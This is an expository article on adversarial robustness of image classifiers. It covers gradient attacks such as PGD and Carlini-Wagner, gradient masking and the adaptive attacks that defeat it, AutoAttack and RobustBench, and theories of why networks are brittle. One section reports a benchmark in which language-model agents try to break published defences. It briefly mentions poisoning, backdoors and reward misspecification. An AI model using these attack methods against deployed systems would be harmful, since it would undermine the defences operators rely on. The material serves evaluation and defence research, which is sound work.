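# Brittleness and Robustness of AI Systems under Adversarial, Perturbed and Poisoned Conditions

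## What it means for a learned system to be brittle or robust

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. It is brittle when it does well on ordinary tests but a small or unfamiliar change to its input, surroundings or training data makes it fail. It is robust to a specified kind of change when it keeps working under that change.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, on randomly chosen pictures that it labelled correctly. For each picture, they ran a numerical search for a very small change to the pixels that would make the network label it "ostrich", and the search kept succeeding. The altered pictures look the same as the originals. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel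 scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

The same paper also compares random noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, which the search had fitted to the classifier, reduced accuracy to 0%. Changes built for one network also caused errors in another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection, built adversarial examples against the first, and enlarged the changes somewhat. The second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of equal size.

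Spammers had already been evading learned filters for most of a decade by padding their messages with innocent words. The surprise was that such a small change to an input could fool a network that otherwise performed so well.

### Why a good test score misses this

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, written together as θ. It takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the answer for x is from the true label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss on a collection of labelled examples, and engineers then test the result on examples that they held back. Both collections normally come from the same source, which one can describe as a probability distribution D over pairs of inputs and labels. The average on the held-back examples estimates the *ordinary risk*:

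R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], the expected loss over pairs (x, y) from D.

This is a sound estimate for D, but it weights every input by how often D generates it, so an input that D almost never generates has almost no effect on the result. If a classifier always gets a certain kind of image wrong, and that kind turns up once in a million draws, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 99% chance of containing none. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may be like this. They may be extremely improbable as draws from D, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to practically every real image, much as there is a fraction close to every point on a line. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

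The test score has a second limit, which does not depend on rare inputs. If the system is used on data from another distribution, D′, one cannot infer anything about its risk under D′ from its risk under D without assuming something about how the two distributions are related.

### Robust risk, norms and threat models

To ask about nearby inputs directly, one has to change the quantity. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a set S of allowed changes and put a worst case inside the average:

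ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over every change δ in S.

This is the *robust risk*. The altered versions of x that S permits make up the perturbation set. An example is first drawn from D, as before, and the adversary then picks the most damaging permitted change for that particular example. Because the expectation is still over ordinary data, a low robust risk means that answers are stable around typical inputs, but does not guarantee stability everywhere in the space of possible images.

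S is part of a *threat model*, a statement of what an adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the system. An adversary might have the weights, or might only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. The maximum in the formula assumes an adversary that always finds the worst change in S.

For images, researchers usually state the size of a change as a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the threat model allows, so a value of ε means very little unless the norm is also given. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, because each pixel has three colour values. A budget of ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and if all of them move that far, the ℓ2 length of the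 change is about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let an adversary change three colour values all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

It is reasonable to demand robustness to the smallest perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when every coordinate differs by less than that. Above that scale, norms only crudely measure what people notice. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left can change many colour values a great deal, but no viewer would care. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defends the norm on the modest ground that it makes the adversary's power explicit and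 reproducible.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

Many disturbances have no adversary behind them. A camera sensor adds noise, and the noise does not hunt for the weak point of a classifier. For such cases one can replace the maximum over S with a probability. Let ω be a distribution over changes and f(x) the classifier's answer. The *probabilistic robustness* at an example (x, y) is then

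PR(x, y) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ random according to ω,

and one minus this number is the chance of failure. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the idea to work by Webb and colleagues in 2018.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that probabilistic robustness is never lower than worst-case robustness over the same set S. The worst-case score is 1 if no change in S produces an error and 0 if some change does. If it is 1, random changes from S cannot produce an error either, so probabilistic robustness is also 1. If it is 0, probabilistic robustness cannot be lower, because a probability is never negative. They also prove that if an adversary can choose the distribution ω, including distributions that put all their weight on a single change, the lowest achievable probabilistic robustness equals the worst-case score.

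### A linear classifier, worked through

How far apart the random case and the worst case can be is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to do by hand. It computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight and adding up the results, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. (The arithmetic ignores the fact that a pixel cannot go below black or above full brightness.)

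An adversary who wants to push the score down lowers every colour value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight, each by the full ε. Every coordinate then contributes in the same direction, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each coordinate, keeping the size of each step at ε. The contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their typical size grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates:

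(8/255) × √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017.

The second change is as large as the first in either norm but moves the score about 55 times less, a factor of roughly the square root of 3,072. Suppose an image has a score of 0.5, well within the range for "cat". The adversary's change is more than enough to turn it into "dog". The coin tosses would have to land about 29 standard deviations from their average to do the same, which has a probability below one in 10 to the power 179. The image is therefore extremely robust to random changes of this size but not robust in the worst case.

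More pixels make the gap wider. At 64 × 64 pixels, with weights of the same size, the worst-case shift is about 3.9 and the random one about 0.035. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that the total effect grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, even though the largest change to any single coordinate stays fixed. They also tested worst-case changes on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 in the worst direction. A person can still read the digits after this change.

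Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the distance from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. They proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, the distance along a random direction in d dimensions is typically greater than the shortest ℓ2 distance by a factor of order √d, even for nonlinear classifiers such as deep networks. If an adversary can combine m random directions freely, the factor drops to √(d/m). On four combinations of network and image collection, with m as small as a hundredth of d, the average measured distance was within 10% of this formula. An adversary who controls only 1% of the directions therefore needs a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. So a classifier's tolerance of random noise gives it little protection against noise that an adversary controls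 even slightly.

### Robust to what?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, provide figures for a single network under several of these measures. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it gets right, was 94.85%. Under uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per colour value, 97.64% of its right answers stayed right on average. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. (The paper states no separate budget for the attack; its adversarially trained models used 8/255.)

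Accuracy under random noise depends on the noise distribution as well as the network. At a noise radius of 0.12, it fell to 47.07% for uniform noise, 30.60% for Gaussian noise and 29.79% for Laplace noise, which produces large values more often. Training on uniform noise raised accuracy under uniform noise to 70.48% but left accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.0%. Random tests can also miss rare failures. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each image, so they would miss a failure that affects one copy in a thousand about 90% of the time.

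Calling this network robust or brittle has no definite meaning unless we specify a set of changes or a distribution over them. Each of the numbers is defined relative to one of these, just as the ordinary risk is defined relative to D.

Researchers disagree about which measure of robustness to use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and presents probabilistic robustness as a middle way. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that the probability is usually the more practical measure. Safety engineers already work with failure rates, such as the chance that an emergency shutdown system fails when needed, and they require the rate to be acceptably low, not zero. This approach seems right for sensor noise but wrong for an attacker, who does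 not choose inputs at random. Even for noise, it depends on knowing the noise distribution ω, and as Wang and colleagues point out, people rarely do. Gaussian and uniform noise are popular mainly because they are convenient.

### Where the disturbance enters

So far, every change has been to the input of a finished system. A system can also be disturbed at other points, and these are easiest to tell apart with a single example, such as a car that reads road signs.

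An adversary who puts tape on a sign changes one input at a time and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so robust risk is the natural measure. Distribution shift can happen without an adversary, as when a car trained only on summer photographs is driven in winter. The snowy images are not copies of summer images altered by at most ε, so a perturbation set hardly applies, and the relevant measure is the ordinary risk under the new distribution.

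Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An adversary might add mislabelled photographs to the training set, which changes the learned parameters θ. A claim of robustness to poisoning must therefore be about the training procedure, and specifically how bad the resulting model can be if an adversary controls, for instance, 1% of the examples. A poisoner may also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern.

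If the system also drives the car, it may be a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns a policy (a rule for picking actions from what it observes) by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Such an agent can fail in all the ways described above and in two others. Another driver may behave in ways that never came up in training, either by accident or to exploit the policy. The reward may also be a poor measure of what the designers wanted, so that the agent scores well while doing the wrong thing, even if nobody has perturbed anything.

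A defence at one of these points may not help at another. Zhao's monograph gives the example of adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs altered to maximise its own error. This can make the finished classifier more robust to small input changes without revealing a backdoor in the training data. Removing outliers from the training data also doesn't prove anything about the classifier's answers near a given input.

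### Surviving attacks and proving that none exists

The maximum in the robust risk is very hard to compute for a deep network. Researchers usually run an attack, an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for an error, and measure robust accuracy under that attack by counting the inputs on which it fails. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between the claim that nobody has found an adversarial example yet and the claim that none exists. A failed search does not establish the second claim, because the search may have been weak, or the network's gradients, which most attacks follow, may have been uninformative.

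A more thorough search for attacks gives stronger evidence of robustness, but not proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses could still exist.

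A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the answer. For the linear classifier, no allowed change can move the score by more than 0.96, so every correctly classified image whose score is farther than that from zero is safe. For every image closer to zero, the calculation above gives a working attack. This leaves no image undecided, whereas in deep networks some generally remain so. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct answer and a proof, is a lower bound on the share that is robust. Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, and the inputs in between have been neither broken nor proved safe. A certificate also covers only its own perturbation set. One for ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ does not cover the same picture shifted one pixel to the left if any colour value then changes by more than 8 steps.

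## How adversarial inputs are found and robust accuracy is measured

For a linear classifier, the worst permitted change can be calculated directly from the signs of the weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so attacks have to search for a harmful change, and most do so by following a gradient. Training computes how fast the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and instead computes how fast the loss changes with each colour value of the image (the gradient ∇ₓL), then adjusts the image to raise the loss.

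### From one step to many

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so each colour value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, this is exactly the worst-case change calculated earlier. In a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only close to x, and it may be very different once 3,072 colour values have each moved by 8 brightness steps.

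Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the usual test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, f(xₜ) is the network's list of scores for that image, one per label, and α is the step size. The projection P moves any colour value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The search starts from the original image plus random noise within the budget, so repeated runs can explore different regions.

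The table shows how one step changes three colour values, in units of 1/255. The budget is 8 and the step size is 2, as in most of the tests in *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 200 | 252 |
| Current altered image | 107 | 195 | 254 |
| Gradient | +0.031 | −0.0004 | +0.2 |
| After the step | 109 | 193 | 256 |
| After projection | 108 | 193 | 255 |

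Value A exceeds its limit of 100 + 8, so the projection returns it to 108. Value C is still within its budget but is capped at 255, the maximum pixel value. Value B moves as far as the others, although its gradient is tiny, because under ℓ∞ each coordinate has its own budget, and changing one less does not allow another to change more. Under ℓ2 the coordinates share one budget, so the projection shrinks the whole change instead. With a budget of 1.0, it would multiply a change of length 1.25 by 0.8.

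Projecting inside the loop can make an attack much more successful. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested attacks with a limit on the sum of all absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) and a cap on the change to each coordinate. The success rate was up to 88 percentage points higher when the search respected the cap at every step than when they clipped the finished image. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation after the search can no longer compensate elsewhere in the image.

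### What to maximise

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. Raising this loss makes the true label less probable, but the network makes an error only if another label becomes more probable than the true one. A failed attack can therefore have a higher loss than a successful one. Liu and colleagues give an example with ten labels. In one altered image, the true label had a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196. In another altered version of the same image, the true label had 34.74% and a wrong label 57.45%, so the attack succeeded with a loss of 1.057.

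On one adversarially trained network, they found 190 test images on which PGD failed and a different attack succeeded. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the other attack's successes. Their own attack first lowers the probability of the true label. In later stages, it pushes down the strongest competing labels one after another so that a single wrong label can rise. It failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

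### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for an error. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, whatever its size. The best-known one is from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. If any wrong label will do, the ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( z_y − max z_i , 0 ),

where z_y is the score of the true label for the altered image x + δ, and the inner maximum runs over the other labels i. The second term drops to zero as soon as a wrong label catches up with the true one. The constant c sets how much an error is worth compared with a smaller change. If c is too low, the best solution is to leave the label as it was, and if c is too high, the change comes out larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries different values of c and homes in on the lowest that still produces an error.

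An attack of this type returns a distance for every image, and these distances give the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε. Suppose it fools a classifier on four images at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Robust accuracy is then 75% at ε = 0.3, 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 0.8. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the graph of robust accuracy against ε the robustness–perturbation curve and argue that evaluators should report all of it. They also note that the search may miss a smaller perturbation that causes an error, so each distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

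### Attacks without access to the gradient

An adversary who can only submit images and read the network's scores can still estimate a gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time and measuring how the scores change. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this takes thousands of queries per step, so practical attacks are usually less systematic. Square Attack changes the colours in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and tries again. An adversary who can see only the final label can start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

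An adversary can also attack a model with few or no queries to it. The adversary trains a separate network, perhaps on labels obtained from the target, uses that network's gradients to find adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. This is a real threat because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, as they did between Szegedy and colleagues' two digit classifiers. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers limited protection. The next section discusses why adversarial examples transfer.

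### Why the result is an upper bound

Robust accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss damaging changes that exist. Liu and colleagues report that one adversarially trained network correctly classified 43.45% of test images under PGD and 43.72% under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. Each attack broke some images that the other missed, so only 41.88% were classified correctly under both. Liu and colleagues' own attack lowered the figure to 41.21%, and these results don't show how much further another attack could lower it.

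An attack with a small budget is sometimes enough to reject a defence, because extra effort can only lower the estimate. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new defence with a small budget and comparing its curve with that of an established defence that has already been attacked with a large budget. They drop the new defence if its curve is lower everywhere. This is sensible as triage, but it compares two upper bounds, and a better attack might later lower the established defence's curve too.

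### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers learned early on that a failed attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded against it every time. Distillation had made the network's scores so large that the probability of the predicted label rounded to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. The gradient of the loss then rounded to zero, so the older attacks that relied on it failed. Carlini and Wagner used the gradient of the scores instead, which was still usable.

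This is known as gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Gradient masking is easy to produce. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Small changes to a colour value then almost never change the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays where it started. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the defence as normal but computing the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. If a defence randomly resizes the image instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random resizings.

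Both tricks are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to examine nine defences from papers accepted at a single conference. All nine claimed robustness against an adversary with full access, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had described it was also among the nine, and its claims held up.

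Later defences were tested somewhat better, but many still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences whose inventors had mostly tried adaptive attacks of their own, and defeated all thirteen. The inventors had often reused an attack built for another defence, or had attacked only part of their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

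A defence's inventors have a conflict of interest when they test it, since they gain nothing by breaking it. But I don't think this explains all of the failures, because attacking a new defence well is difficult.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a checklist for evaluators in 2019. Among other things, it asks them to design adaptive attacks, to use several different attacks, and to check that each has converged. Croce and Hein (2020) packaged much of this advice as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic convergence checks and the variety of attacks. The attacks are:

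- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss divides the lead of the best wrong label over the true one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at particular labels. It treats the decision boundary as locally flat and steps towards the nearest point on it.
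- Square Attack, which uses only queries and so does not depend on the gradient.

The ratio in the second attack addresses the problem with distillation. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that it rounds to zero. The ratio stays the same because the factor cancels.

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its budgets include 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. These rules exclude the rounding defence above, defences that add random noise, and those that clean up each image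 by an iterative search, because a fixed set of attacks is likely to overrate them. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower a defence's score.

AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### What AutoAttack misses

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a defence invented after the set was chosen. Yu and colleagues studied one such defence, which gives each real label a matching dummy label. A network for ten classes then has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat", and the system answers "cat" if either scores highest. Training steers ordinary cat pictures towards "cat" and adversarially altered ones towards "dummy cat".

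An ordinary attack is designed to raise any other output above "cat". Training makes "dummy cat" the easiest one to raise, and the final answer is then still correct. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes down both outputs, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 32.01% after 100 steps of the new attack and to 29.52% under a 1,000-step version. The accuracy of two other defences of the same type fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

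More computation would not have closed this gap. AutoAttack ran for 4,900 steps, and the new attack surpassed that result on the first defence at its third step. The dummy-label network has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's three conditions would not exclude it.

For conventional defences, the errors are much smaller. Scionis and colleagues assembled sets of minimum-norm attacks using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image, the sets gave robust accuracies on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's at the standard ℓ2 budgets. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the new set 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most of the defences were built for, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points. The sets contain only gradient-based attacks, so they would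 be a poor choice against defences that mask gradients.

They are more critical of testing at a single budget. When they ran AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking also depended on the norm, and by their summary score over all budgets, the network that came first under ℓ∞ was sixteenth under ℓ2. A leaderboard position at one norm and one ε is therefore weak evidence of robustness in general.

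### What it costs

AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it needs more queries against stronger defences. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, it used 192 queries per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

On large networks, an attack's running time can determine whether it is used at all. Liu and colleagues compared attacks on six ImageNet networks but ran AutoAttack on only one, where it took 111.92 hours on a single graphics processor. Their own attack took 3.12 hours on that network, which misclassified 70.31% of images under their attack and 70.52% under AutoAttack. In their tests on smaller images, their attack was on average 0.25 percentage points weaker than AutoAttack. Replacing Auto-PGD with their attack within AutoAttack made AutoAttack 0.41 percentage points stronger.

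Other researchers save time by running less of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses 40 steps instead of 100, tests a quarter of the images, and omits the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images remain correctly classified as a result, which makes the defence look better. The smaller sample also adds noise. With 2,500 images and a robust accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between attacks described here.

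### Can language models break defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and there are far more published defences than people willing to attack them. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models could do this work. They began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

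A model receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of them. By the main criterion, a defence is broken if its accuracy falls below half of its original value. The researchers' agent, a language model that can read files and run code, works in four stages: it gets the defence to run on an image, makes the computation differentiable, tries a single gradient-sign step, and then extends this to projected gradient descent (PGD).

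In the March 2025 preprint, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The preprint gives the second figure as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (11 of 51, or 21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on the exercises' tidy code was a poor guide to success on real defences.

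Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A gradient-sign attack worked on 13, and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. The last stages, however, exposed a gap in understanding. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take gradient steps but never worked out why they made no progress.

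Scores were higher in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models were released by mid-2025, so the results are at most a lower bound on what the models of late 2026 can do.

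## Why trained networks are brittle

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. It does not explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit, or why separately trained networks make the same mistakes on the same altered images. One explanation is that the training data contain useful but fragile patterns. Another is that networks store too many concepts in too few dimensions. Mathematicians have proved that, in some settings, robustness needs far more data or far larger networks than ordinary accuracy does.

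### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label, but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary images:

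E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over the perturbation set.

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but its correlation with the label turns negative under the worst changes.

A feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values is on average 0.05 above some neutral level for cats and 0.05 below it for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single value is almost useless for telling the two apart, but the sum of all 3,072 identifies the class 99.7% of the time, because the small differences add up faster than the noise does. An adversary who moves every value by 0.1 toward the other class, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, makes the sum wrong 99.7% of the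 time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using this sum.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for every training image. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in a fixed order, so that every deer, for example, got the target "dog".
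3. They changed each image slightly, by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, to make the network give the target class.
4. They relabelled the altered image with its target. To a person, the result looks like the original collection with the wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed order. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

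The lower figure, 43.7% on the fixed-order version, is the stronger evidence. In the random version, an attack towards "dog" may add a faint trace of something visibly dog-like that a network could learn from. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear model on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the random version, so visible features may explain part of the network's result there. On the fixed-order version it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The visible content in that version points to the wrong class, so a network that had learned what deer look like would call a deer a dog. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes, and the network must often have relied on them over the visible shapes.

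This also offers an explanation for transfer. Two networks that learn from the same kind of data are likely to pick up many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-order images, which they had built with a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18). The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

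### Errors that belong to a single network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. He used eleven ResNet-18s trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack combined a gradient that pushed one network towards the target class with a gradient that kept the other ten predicting the true label.

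With a budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it was built for. Only 0.8% of the attempts also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images. A network trained on them classified 2.5% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when ordinary PGD produced the training images. It had learned the visible content, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

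He also constructed a task in which, by any reasonable definition, the data have no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. A network that matches a wrong label in the middle of correct ones has to change its output steeply over a short distance, and an adversary exploits that steepness.

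Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. As long as some come from useful features, fixing the other errors will not solve the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as one would expect from their explanation of transfer.

### How common each kind is

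Both kinds exist, but it was unclear which kind attacks normally find. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. For every successful attack, they took the difference between the copies' average output on the original image and on the altered one, and divided it by the typical difference between two real images of the classes involved. A score near 1 means that the copies' output changes about as much as if the class had really changed. If the score is near 0, their output hardly changes, so the error is peculiar to the attacked network. The paper calls these cases adversarial bugs.

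The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

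At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every attack on the ordinary network changed features that the copies also used, but at 1/255 most attacks did not. Exploiting a bug often seems to take a smaller change than reversing a useful feature, although PGD seems to end up changing useful features when the budget is large enough. These figures cover only the attacks that PGD finds. Bugs also exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran searched for them and found them for nearly every image.

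The score also depends on transfer, so using it as evidence that useful features cause transfer would be circular. In one check that avoids this problem, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to altered images. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of images made with Nakkiran's method went back to the true label. The network saw these operations during training, so useful features survive them.

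### What counts as a feature of the data

The weakest part of the account is its definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every data distribution has features that meet it. Such a feature can be made by taking a robust feature and adding a term that is zero on all real images but very sensitive to changes away from them. The resulting feature is useful and fragile, but its fragility has nothing to do with the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but answer that a network could not have learned to classify clean photographs from them.

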